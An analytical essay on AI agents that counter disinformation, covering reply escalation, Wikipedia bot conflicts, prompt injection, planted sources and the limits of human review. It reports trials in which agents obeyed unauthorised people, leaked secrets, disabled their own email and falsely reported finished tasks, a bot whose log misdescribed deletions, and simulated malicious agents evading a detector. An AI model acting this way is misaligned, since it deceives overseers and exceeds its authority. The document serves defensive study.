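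The speed of AI agents would help a government answer a rumour before it spreads, but it would also let a bad order do more harm before it was stopped. About nine months passed between Facebook's first warning to the Pentagon and the National Security Council's instruction to stop. At FactFinderAI's average rate, one account would post more than 80,000 replies in that time.

Automation would make some operations easier to deny. A language model can write idiomatic Tagalog, generate a new face for every persona and post at irregular times, which removes many of the clues that exposed the French, Russian and American operators. Some clues would remain, because agents also need an internet connection. X used internet addresses and browser data to tie more than 150 accounts to US Central Command and its contractors in Tampa. A government could also blame the software. When FactFinderAI attacked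 Israel's own account, outsiders could not tell who was responsible for the bot, and a state that owned such a bot would have good reason not to admit it.

People made the decisions that did the most damage, which were to forge photographs in the Central African Republic and to frighten Filipinos about a vaccine. Better software would not have changed those decisions, and a more capable agent would have carried them out more efficiently. Diplomats argued against the vaccine campaign, and former military officials later described it to Reuters, which interviewed more than two dozen officials, contractors and researchers. If a few officers could run the same campaign with a team of agents, fewer people would be in a position to object or tell a reporter.

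## How do opponents react to a defensive agent?

French and Russian operators in the Central African Republic traded accusations for months after they found each other's fake accounts. People had to write those posts, but two AI agents could carry on such an argument day and night without anyone deciding it was worth continuing.

Opponents may benefit from the extra attention that an agent's reply brings, and a government friendly to them may punish the people who fight disinformation. Anyone who works out how an agent chooses its targets can also try to misdirect it.

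### A simple model of escalation

Suppose agent A answers each hostile post with an average of *a* replies, and an opposing agent B answers each reply with an average of *b* new hostile posts. This is only an illustration, since no published trial seems to have measured *a* and *b* for defensive agents.

One hostile post draws *a* replies, and those replies draw *ab* new hostile posts. Each round is therefore *ab* times as large as the one before. If *ab* is below 1, the exchange dies out, and the total number of posts, including the first, is:

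total posts = (1 + a) ÷ (1 − ab)

If *ab* is above 1, the exchange grows without limit.

| a | b | ab | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Dies out after 4 posts on average |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Dies out after 10 posts |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Dies out after 20 posts |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Continues forever at the same volume |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | After ten rounds, each round is 38 times as large as the first |

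The total rises steeply as *ab* approaches 1, so an agent that seems harmless in a small trial could start long arguments if its opponents became slightly more responsive. The operator controls only *a*. If *b* is 1.2, an agent that answers every hostile post starts an exchange that keeps growing, but answering only half of them ends the exchange after fewer than four posts on average.

A hard cap on replies is safer because it works even if the operator doesn't know *b*. Suppose agent A may write at most three replies in a thread. If *b* is 1.2, agent B writes up to 3.6 answers on average, so the thread stops at about 7.6 posts, including the first. But a cap on each thread doesn't help much if B keeps starting new ones, since A could still write 3,000 replies across a thousand threads. The operator therefore also needs a daily limit, like the quota that X sets for AI note writers. The disadvantage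 of these limits is that B gets the last word and could use up A's daily allowance with trivial posts before publishing a serious falsehood.

The model treats *a* and *b* as fixed, although people get bored and platforms limit how fast accounts can post. It also leaves out bystanders, who may have written some of the extra replies that GPT-4's counter-messages attracted in the Polish trial.

### The Wikipedia bot wars

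Wikipedia has the best-documented conflicts between automated accounts. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) studied how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions during Wikipedia's first ten years. Over that period, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people three times. When one bot had reverted another, the second had also reverted the first in 46% of pairs, compared with 9% for people. Reverts between bots were typically about a month apart, and some conflicts lasted for years.

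Bots make far more edits than people, which explains much of the gap between 105 reverts per bot and three per person. On English Wikipedia, only about 0.2% of bots' edits reverted another bot, whereas about 8% of people's edits reverted another person.

A revert may also have nothing to do with conflict. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) showed this through a reading of the edits themselves. When an editor renames an article, a bot changes the old titles so that they lead straight to the new one. If another editor later restores the old name, a second bot reverses those changes. The database records this as a revert, but both bots did what their developers intended. This upkeep and similar work on links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of the bot reverts in articles. Geiger and Halfaker estimate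 that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflict. Both have worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but they published their data and code so that others could check the result.

Their estimate is more convincing than the original interpretation. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained language links, and thought it had probably ended when Wikipedia centralised those links in 2013. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still repeats the original claim that pairs of bots reverted each other for years without anyone noticing.

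A few of the fights were real. From April 2010 to October 2012, one bot kept adding long-format links to a list of mathematics topics and another kept shortening them, 41 times in all. In July 2016, a faulty bot began deleting references and a second bot restored them. They reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one page. In both cases, each bot answered each edit with one of its own, so *ab* was 1 and the fight continued at a steady rate until someone told a developer, who fixed the problem.

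The faulty bot's log would have misled anyone who relied on it. It described each deletion as rescuing a source.

Wikipedia is close to a best case for defensive agents. Its bots need approval, have known operators and work for the same encyclopedia, and administrators can block any bot that malfunctions. The two sides in an information conflict have no common authority that can approve or block their agents. If their agents get stuck in an argument, one developer can alert the other, but this won't help if the other developer wants the argument to continue.

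### Language models in simulated crises

Wikipedia's bots followed fixed rules, whereas an agent built on a language model could choose to back down. In simulated international crises, however, models often escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models showed initial escalation. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

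Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them, even when losing. The most conciliatory action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of actions. All-out nuclear war was rare, with one instance chosen deliberately and two caused by the simulation's random accidents.

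The rules of the game also had a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline because it was so passive, but it won 75% of games with a deadline, partly by escalating sharply near the end. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 320 games. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. The share fell to 42.5% when the agents could communicate and rose to 100% when they knew the game would last exactly ten rounds.

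The largest of these tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), collected about 380,000 answers on nuclear policy from eight models and had less dramatic results. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

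These results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in an online argument. Researchers told the models to act for states in conflict and gave them menus of actions that included military force. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only the model's side has nuclear weapons, the opponent cannot retaliate, and the model takes over after nine scripted rounds of escalation. The study presents the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

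Other set-ups produce calmer behaviour. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four crisis simulations based on real events. The models' choices were close to people's in the early rounds but diverged later, and their explanations focused mostly on stability and cooperation.

The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is probably the most useful result for an operator. If a model's answer to the same prompt can change between runs, one calm test conversation is weak evidence that an agent will stay calm in thousands of real ones. Operators could measure *b* more directly by running their agent against a hostile one on a closed test platform.

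### How people respond to being challenged

Many opponents will be people, and a challenge may drive some of them away. In *No Love Among Haters*, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) examined 25 hateful forums on Reddit. Newcomers who received a reply to their first comment were less likely to become active there than similar newcomers who received none. In ordinary forums of similar size, replies had the opposite effect. Hickey and colleagues think hostile replies explain the difference. However, the newcomers may have taken their views elsewhere, and they were less committed than the established accounts a defensive agent would usually face.

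Studies have found different effects from counter-messages. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a research review, describes one study in which counter-messages encouraged discussion in some cases but also led to more hateful comments. In another study it describes, correcting the false information in hate speech made participants more willing to see violence as legitimate.

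A visible Community Note seems less likely to start an argument. After accounts received their first note, their later posts drew fewer replies on average, mostly in the first week, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*.

Influencers may keep an argument going because it brings them attention. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026), posts criticising opponents received 2.18 times as many retweets as posts with no opposition, and antagonising posts received 1.62 times as many. Critical posts may have covered more newsworthy events, so tone may not have caused the whole difference. Still, an influencer corrected by an agent could gain more from complaining about the agent than from ignoring it. For such an influencer, *b* could be well above 1 even if the correction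 was polite and accurate.

### When a reply makes a post more visible

KFF's *From Margins to Mainstream* warns that correcting misinformation may increase its visibility, repetition and engagement. The risk is clearest for obscure posts. An agent with 10,000 followers that reposts a rumour seen by 40 people could easily show it to more people than the original post did.

A reply may also affect how a platform ranks the post. X ranks posts in its main feed by predicting how likely each user is to like, reply to or share them, then multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results. The company published the weights in August 2026, as Slashdot noted. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply.

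Suppose X's model predicts a 4% chance that a user will like a post and a 1% chance that the user will reply. These contribute 0.02 and 0.05 to the score, or 0.07 together. If the predicted chance of a reply rises to 2%, the two terms add up to 0.12.

The formula uses predictions about each viewer and doesn't count replies already posted, so one reply is not equivalent to ten likes. An agent's reply would raise the score only if it raised the model's prediction of replies from others, and the published code can't show whether it does. A higher score also doesn't bring a proportional increase in readers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that an earlier version of the formula multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but that their reach could have grown by more or less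 than that.

Researchers told Engadget that the code X released in early 2026 did not offer the kind of transparency they needed to understand how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August release added the weights, but outsiders still need experiments to measure the effect of a reply.

The evidence is mixed on whether replies to a false post widen its audience. False news posts receive more replies than true ones but fewer likes and reposts, according to *From News Source Sharers to Post Viewers* (2024), possibly because people reply to debunk them. A ranking system that favors posts with many replies could therefore promote a post partly because people are objecting to it. But the extra discussion in the Polish trial did not seem to widen the posts' audience.

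Community notes avoid most of this problem. After a note appeared on a post, growth in replies fell by 21.9%, according to *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025). Views fell by a similar proportion. Total replies fell by only about 6.9%, because most had arrived before the note.

*Correcting What's True*, an experiment on health misinformation, found that people should not share a false story to debunk it, because audiences take sharing as an endorsement. Two replies debunking the story, however, reduced belief in it. A defensive agent should therefore reply under a false post instead of reposting it. It should also leave posts alone when hardly anyone has seen them.

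### When a government retaliates

Governments can retaliate against people who fight disinformation. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor American opinions. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four leaders of groups that campaign against disinformation or online hate: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of Germany's HateAid. Ahmed lived in the US as a permanent resident, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

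The administration called their work extraterritorial censorship. This concern has some basis because platforms often apply one set of rules worldwide, so European pressure can affect what Americans can post. European officials answered that the EU had the right to regulate companies that operate there. Earlier that month, the EU had fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data, not over the removal of posts.

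None of the five is known to have run a defensive agent. The bans followed years of disagreement over regulation, not a spiral of automated replies, so a cap on an agent's replies would not have prevented them. But operators of defensive agents may face similar retaliation. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the State Department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking or content moderation. An engineer who builds defensive agents might well attract the same scrutiny. Some operators could respond by hiding who they are, but they would then lose the main advantage of open rebuttal.

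### Baiting an agent into attacking the wrong people

An opponent may exploit the agent rather than argue with it. In 2015 Coca-Cola ran an automated Twitter campaign that turned negative messages into pictures made of text. The website Gawker fed it lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, Coca-Cola's account repeated them, and the company suspended the campaign. The campaign was not meant to fight disinformation, but it shows how easily outsiders can exploit an account that responds predictably to messages.

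The worse danger for a defensive agent is that someone will provoke it into attacking a legitimate speaker, such as a journalist or a political rival. False reports can do similar harm, but an accusation from the agent looks more credible because the agent acts on its own judgement and in its operator's name.

Ordinary accuracy figures don't measure the risk that opponents will trick an agent into attacking the wrong people, because they count accidental mistakes, while an opponent chooses which mistakes the agent will make. Suppose an agent acts on 1,000 posts a day and is right about 900 of them. If opponents trick it into attacking five well-known journalists as well, its precision only drops from 90% to 89.6%. A random check of 50 actions would miss all five journalists more than three-quarters of the time. The operator would do better to check any action against a prominent account separately,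 and to investigate when the agent suddenly starts acting against someone it had left alone.

### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the post it is examining as text, and it can't always distinguish between them. An opponent can therefore hide instructions in a post, a profile or a web page and hope that the agent will follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A defensive agent is unusually exposed because it has to read material written by its opponents.

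The best evidence on live agents comes from a two-week trial described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The six agents had email accounts, access to a chat service, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

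The researchers documented eleven cases, most of them failures. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to people who impersonated their owners. Unsafe practices and libellous claims spread from one agent to another. In one case, a loop wasted computing resources. In another, an agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not, much like the Wikipedia bot that described its deletions as rescues.

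Some attacks failed. Agents recognised that a malicious instruction broadcast to them violated policy, refused to help forge emails and resisted some attempts at manipulation. The trial doesn't show how often attacks succeed, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and a single success was enough to prove a weakness.

None of the agents was fighting disinformation. They also acted on their own less than the title suggests. People started most of their actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. But they had powers that a defensive agent doesn't need, including the ability to rewrite their own operating instructions.

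An operator can remove many of these powers. One model could read hostile posts and return only a verdict from a fixed list, while separate software with no access to the posts decides what to do. A hidden instruction in a post might still change the verdict, but it couldn't make the agent send an email or alter its own rules. This arrangement works well for reporting or suppressing posts, but it is harder to use for counter-messages because the model has to read a post to write a relevant reply.

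### False sources planted for an agent to cite

An opponent can also corrupt the agent's evidence instead of its instructions. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation. The sites have few human readers, so researchers suspect their main purpose is to get into the training data and search results of AI systems.

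In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no useful answer in the rest. They linked to the network's articles in 56 of 450 answers, or 12%.

A later study by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025, found a much smaller effect. Across the four chatbots tested, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited the network mainly when they could find few reliable sources on a subject, and that successful manipulation of the models was a less likely explanation.

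The two results are not directly comparable because the researchers used different chatbots and questions. Some of NewsGuard's questions assumed the false claim was true, and others were written as if by a propagandist asking for help, which would tend to raise the rate. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data on false claims to AI companies. The lower figures are probably a better guide to what an ordinary user would see.

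The risk from planted sources may be underestimated for a defensive agent, which often has to judge new rumours before reliable sources have covered them. An opponent who publishes first could supply most of the evidence that the agent finds. If the agent then cites that evidence in a correction, it endorses the planted source, and other systems may pick up that endorsement.

Operators can limit an agent to approved sources, but this will exclude local witnesses and small news sites that are often the first to report an event accurately. A less restrictive rule would let the agent read any source but act only when at least two independent ones agree. The operator would have to define "independent" carefully, because 150 websites that repeat the same article amount to one source.

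### How hostile agents adapt

Opponents who use AI agents can change tactics as soon as a defence starts to work. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on an artificial social network with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones, all run by a small language model. The malicious agents tried to spread misinformation, reviewed what had worked and shared what they learned.

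Halfway through one version of the simulation, the researchers put a warning on every post by a malicious agent. The malicious agents responded by writing many more new posts and wording them more carefully. In the escalation model, the warnings raised *b*. Yet misinformation spread more slowly, because ordinary agents paid attention to the warnings. An operator who counted only hostile posts would have wrongly concluded that the defence had failed.

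The warnings were unrealistically good, however, since they covered every malicious post without a mistake. On a real platform, more careful wording would help some posts avoid a warning.

In another version, a detector based on GPT-4 looked for malicious agents at regular intervals and banned those it found. The survivors noticed the bans and began to imitate ordinary users, and the detector caught a smaller share of them over time. Its accuracy fell from 94.7% in the second check to 91.3% in the tenth. Even 94.7% is not much better than the 90% a detector would have scored by banning no one, since 90% of the agents were ordinary at the start.

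Malicious agents that coordinated among themselves did more damage than those that took orders from a leader, because they tried a wider range of tactics. Since the self-coordinating agents had no leader, removing one central account would not have stopped them.

Simulated users may be much easier to persuade or warn than real ones, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out emotional decisions and outside regulation. The malicious agents could measure their success by likes and reposts, as real propagandists can. Real propagandists can also see which of their posts a defensive agent answers or gets removed. Each public action gives them another example of what the agent detects, so its accuracy is likely to fall over time unless the operator keeps testing it on new material.

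## Can human reviewers catch the errors?

An operator could have people check an agent's actions, but this takes many reviewers. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each takes one minute to review, the reviews take about 167 hours, enough work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If the number of actions grows tenfold and the operator hires no one, the reviewers have six seconds for each action.

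| Actions a day | Time per action with 21 reviewers | Reviewers needed at 1 minute each | Reviewers needed at 3.4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 2 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 1 minute | 21 | 71 |
| 100,000 | 6 seconds | 208 | 708 |

The last column may be more accurate for difficult posts. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), people with correct AI advice took a median of 3.4 to 3.9 minutes to report an illegal post. They were untrained and had to give reasons, so professionals would probably be faster.

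Reviewers who speed up may also notice less. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a reviewer who checked 60 AI-generated video adverts without AI help. Between the first 20 adverts and the last 20, the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5, and the share of scenes in which the reviewer marked the product as wrong fell from 25% to 12%. These results come from one person, and nobody established which marks were right, so the reviewer may just have stopped raising trivial objections. When the same person saw an AI system's findings on the same adverts, the share stayed between 50% and 61%. That could mean the reviewer paid closer attention or trusted the AI too much.

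### When the machine gives wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

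Sekwenz and colleagues tested a task closer to content moderation. They showed 450 people in Germany a feed with ten ordinary posts and two illegal ones, and asked them to report the illegal posts under the correct law. One group had no AI help, a second saw a single AI recommendation with a short explanation, and a third saw AI-written arguments for and against several laws. For each person with AI help, the researchers made the AI wrong about one of the two illegal posts.

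| Share who chose the correct law | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The arguments made people much better at resisting a mistake. Plausible mistakes, where the AI suggested a closely related law, did the most damage.

An operator who looks only at overall accuracy could still prefer the single recommendation, even though reviewers catch fewer of the AI's errors with it. If these rates held in general, the single recommendation would produce more correct answers whenever the AI was right more than about 86% of the time, and its lead would grow as the AI improved. Above that threshold, its small advantage on correct advice would outweigh its large disadvantage on wrong advice, though the small advantage was not statistically significant.

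Both posts were illegal, so the experiment tests whether people can correct the reason for a report, not whether they would stop an agent from acting against a legitimate post.

People can also reject correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI system that combined several kinds of data. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and more than two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Showing explanations and separate advice for each kind of data made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The published rates imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, so participants, who were right in 62% to 67% of trials, would have done better to accept all its advice.

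If reviewers with the same habits checked 10,000 actions by an agent with 90% precision, they would stop about 350 of the 1,000 mistakes and block about 2,000 of the 9,000 correct actions, at the rates for the fullest display. That might still be worthwhile for account suspensions, where a wrongful action usually does more harm than a missed one, but it would not be worthwhile for polite corrections.

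How well reviewers catch errors depends partly on what they are shown. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people fact-check claims on which the AI model had low confidence. The forms of help that were most useful when the model was right were also the most harmful when it was wrong, so they did not raise accuracy overall. Showing people only the evidence that the AI had found, alongside search results, helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports a related method, in which people and the AI judge each case separately and the operator combines their answers. Both methods take more work than clicking "approve", so they worsen reviewers' shortage of time.

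### Green's critique of required oversight

Laws and company policies often require a person to oversee an automated system. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly cannot notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies expect them to. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can adopt a questionable algorithm and point to the person overseeing it as the safeguard. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

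Green would put the burden of proof on the institution instead. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could use the system.

He was writing about government decisions, but his argument also applies well to defensive agents. An operator whose reviewers have six seconds per action can truthfully announce that a human approves everything the agent does. The claim would reassure regulators and users but change very little. The operator can easily test the review, however, by adding known mistakes to the queue, and can publish the share that reviewers catch.

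### When review works

In some settings, reviewers usually catch the errors, which makes Green's critique less convincing there. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people review requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against a defendant who never responded. Users relied on some of the tool's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more accuracy from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. People working without the tool were less accurate than the tool alone on every legal requirement. The structure of the task probably helped, since reviewers can check the documents for one requirement at a time.

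The reviewers who rejected 406 drafts in the Polish trial also had time to review each draft carefully, since they received fewer than 50 a day on average.

Reviewers need the power to refuse, as well as information and time. American diplomats understood what was wrong with the Pentagon's campaign against a Chinese vaccine and objected to it, but a secret order let commanders ignore them. Having to clear a fixed number of cases an hour, or explain every disagreement with the software to a manager, also limits a moderator's power to refuse, though less severely.

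### Platforms with fewer moderators

Large platforms have been moving away from these conditions. EFF traces part of the shift to 2020, when the pandemic suddenly left companies with fewer human moderators and they relied more on automation. EFF warned at the time that emergency measures often become permanent.

TikTok announced in August 2025 that it planned to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). A committee of British MPs asked how the company would keep users safe. TikTok said evidence showed the cuts would make moderation more effective, but did not share its data or risk assessment (MLex, *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation*, 2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "deeply concerning" (Nation.Cymru, *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation*, 2025).

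TikTok says that automated detection accounted for more than 97% of the 188 million videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026. This figure does not measure how often the software is right. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, and that the two companies were moving part of the work elsewhere as well as investing in AI.

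Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said that in early tests the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, made over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The company promised to replace existing methods only where AI consistently did better, and to keep people involved in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

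These are impressive results on scams and solicitation, where there are strong patterns to find. The gain was much smaller across Meta's later tests, where AI made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. If people were wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 decisions, AI would be wrong in 870.

Meta staff say layoffs have shrunk some moderation teams, but two reports relaying the same Guardian story differ on how much. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the layoffs cut some teams by half or two-thirds, while Dupré writes that some teams still have half or two-thirds of their former staff. Either way, fewer people remain to notice when the software makes mistakes. Employees also complained that there are too few measures of the AI's performance, which Meta disputes, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation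 instead of human reviewers* (2026).

The measured effect on users is unclear. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group counts only the cases it learns about, and more people may have contacted it as it became better known. Meta's own estimates of overall precision rose slightly over about the same period, but precision could still have fallen in politically sensitive cases.

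heise online reports that Meta also trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. If software makes more of those decisions, Meta will have fewer new human judgements to train the next model or check the current one. EFF recommends that people continue to decide appeals, and that automated systems help moderators instead of replacing them.

### What an operator can do with limited staff

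Few operators can afford to review everything, so they have to decide which actions people see and how much damage the rest can do.

With a confidence threshold, the agent acts alone when it is sure and refers doubtful cases to a person. If it refers 20% of 10,000 actions, reviewers need about 33 hours instead of 167. However, they never see the agent's confident mistakes, such as a stored verdict on a rumour that later proved true. They also receive the cases in which people are least able to help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it had got wrong. When people saw the model's suggestions on those questions, 61% still adopted one. People who saw the suggestions did not do significantly better than people without help.

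An operator can also require approval before any action that is hard to reverse, such as deleting an account or contacting the police. If 200 of the 10,000 actions are of this kind, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each in the same 33 hours. Deciding which actions count as irreversible is difficult, because a down-ranked post can be restored, but restoring it the day after an election does little to help its author.

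Delaying the agent's actions takes less of reviewers' time. The agent announces what it intends to do, waits half an hour, and goes ahead unless someone objects. Reviewers can then notice a pattern before it does harm, for example if 500 pending removals all concern the same cartoon. The delay doesn't help if nobody checks the queue, and a false story may spread widely while the agent waits.

Rate limits do not make any single decision better, but they limit the total damage, which is roughly:

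wrong actions = actions per day × share that are wrong × days until someone notices

If a fault makes half of all actions wrong and the operator needs three days to notice, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day makes 15,000 mistakes. Limiting the agent to 1,000 actions a day reduces that to 1,500, but also holds back correct actions during a real emergency.

Random audits make the best use of a small staff's time, because the sample size needed hardly depends on how many actions the agent takes. If reviewers check 400 random actions and find 90% correct, the true precision is probably within three percentage points of that, whether the agent took 10,000 actions or a million. At one minute each, this takes less than seven hours. The sample should include posts that the agent left alone, and reviewers should judge each post before they learn what the agent did, or automation bias will distort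 the audit too.

Audits come too late to help the people affected by the sampled actions, and they often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one action in 1,000, there is about a 67% chance that a sample of 400 actions won't include it. Audits can also miss faults that affect a small language group. If 2% of an agent's actions concern Arabic posts, a sample of 400 contains about eight of them, which is too few to judge by, so the operator has to sample Arabic separately.

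Software can suspend an agent when an audit finds too many mistakes, without waiting for a manager. Suppose reviewers check 100 actions a day, the agent's normal precision is 90%, and the software suspends it whenever they find 20 or more mistakes. A false alarm would occur about once in 500 days. If precision dropped to 70%, the software would suspend the agent on the first day about 99% of the time. This kind of automatic stop could limit the harm from a bug like the one that more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025. Successful appeals can also trigger a stop, but unverified complaints should not, because opponents could then switch the agent off by complaining in bulk.

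Finally, an operator or platform can tie an agent's quota to the measured quality of its work, as X does with AI note writers. This gives developers a reason to prevent mistakes instead of leaving them for reviewers. But its effectiveness depends on how well quality is measured, and an agent can protect its score by choosing easy targets, as X's note writers can.

### ClueBot NG's chosen error rate

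Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, combines several of these safeguards and has reversed edits without human approval since 2010. Most vandalism is obscenity, nonsense or deleted text, which is easier to recognise than a plausible falsehood, so a defensive agent is likely to perform worse than ClueBot NG.

The bot's developers did not start with a confidence level that sounded safe. They started with the share of good edits they were willing to reverse by mistake:

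1. Volunteers label past edits as vandalism or constructive, and a neural network learns to score edits from these examples.
2. The developers choose a maximum false-positive rate.
3. They run the network on labelled edits that it has not seen, and find the score above which it would wrongly flag no more than that share of the constructive ones.
4. The bot reverses new edits that score above this threshold, with exceptions that protect experienced editors, among others.

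In 2010 the chosen false positive rate was 0.25%, and the bot caught over half of all vandalism, according to Wikipedia's trial discussion, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010). One editor posted examples of good-faith edits that the bot had reversed. A developer replied that some false positives were essentially inevitable, and that people generally considered 0.25% "an acceptable price". The developers later lowered the rate to 0.1%, at which the bot catches about 40% of vandalism, according to its user page.

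Suppose 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism. At a false positive rate of 0.25%, the bot reverses about 250 of them and 24 good edits, so 91% of its reversals are correct. At 0.1%, it reverses 200 and about ten good edits, so 95% are correct. The stricter setting wrongly reverses 14 fewer good edits but misses 50 more acts of vandalism. Wikipedia can accept this because volunteers also patrol recent changes.

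Editors can easily contest the bot's reversals. The page history keeps their text, and they can restore it without asking anyone. The bot normally won't reverse the same person on the same page twice in a day, so the two don't keep undoing each other's edits. Its note on each reversal links to a form for reporting a false positive. Volunteers review the reports and can add confirmed mistakes to the training examples.

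A social media platform could copy the practice of choosing an error rate and discussing it publicly. Letting authors undo removals themselves would be harder, because propagandists would undo every one. But a platform could allow this for accounts with a good record, and send only the second dispute to a reviewer.

### Can other AI systems do the checking?

An AI checker costs far less than a person and doesn't get tired. But it shares the first agent's blind spots and may not check thoroughly.

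In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) on the same software tasks. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude models, and two of the researchers work for Anthropic. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal, and no solution could fully meet both, so the agents had to choose a balance. The teams mostly gave up more safety than the single agents did.

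In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower in programs built by teams than in those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

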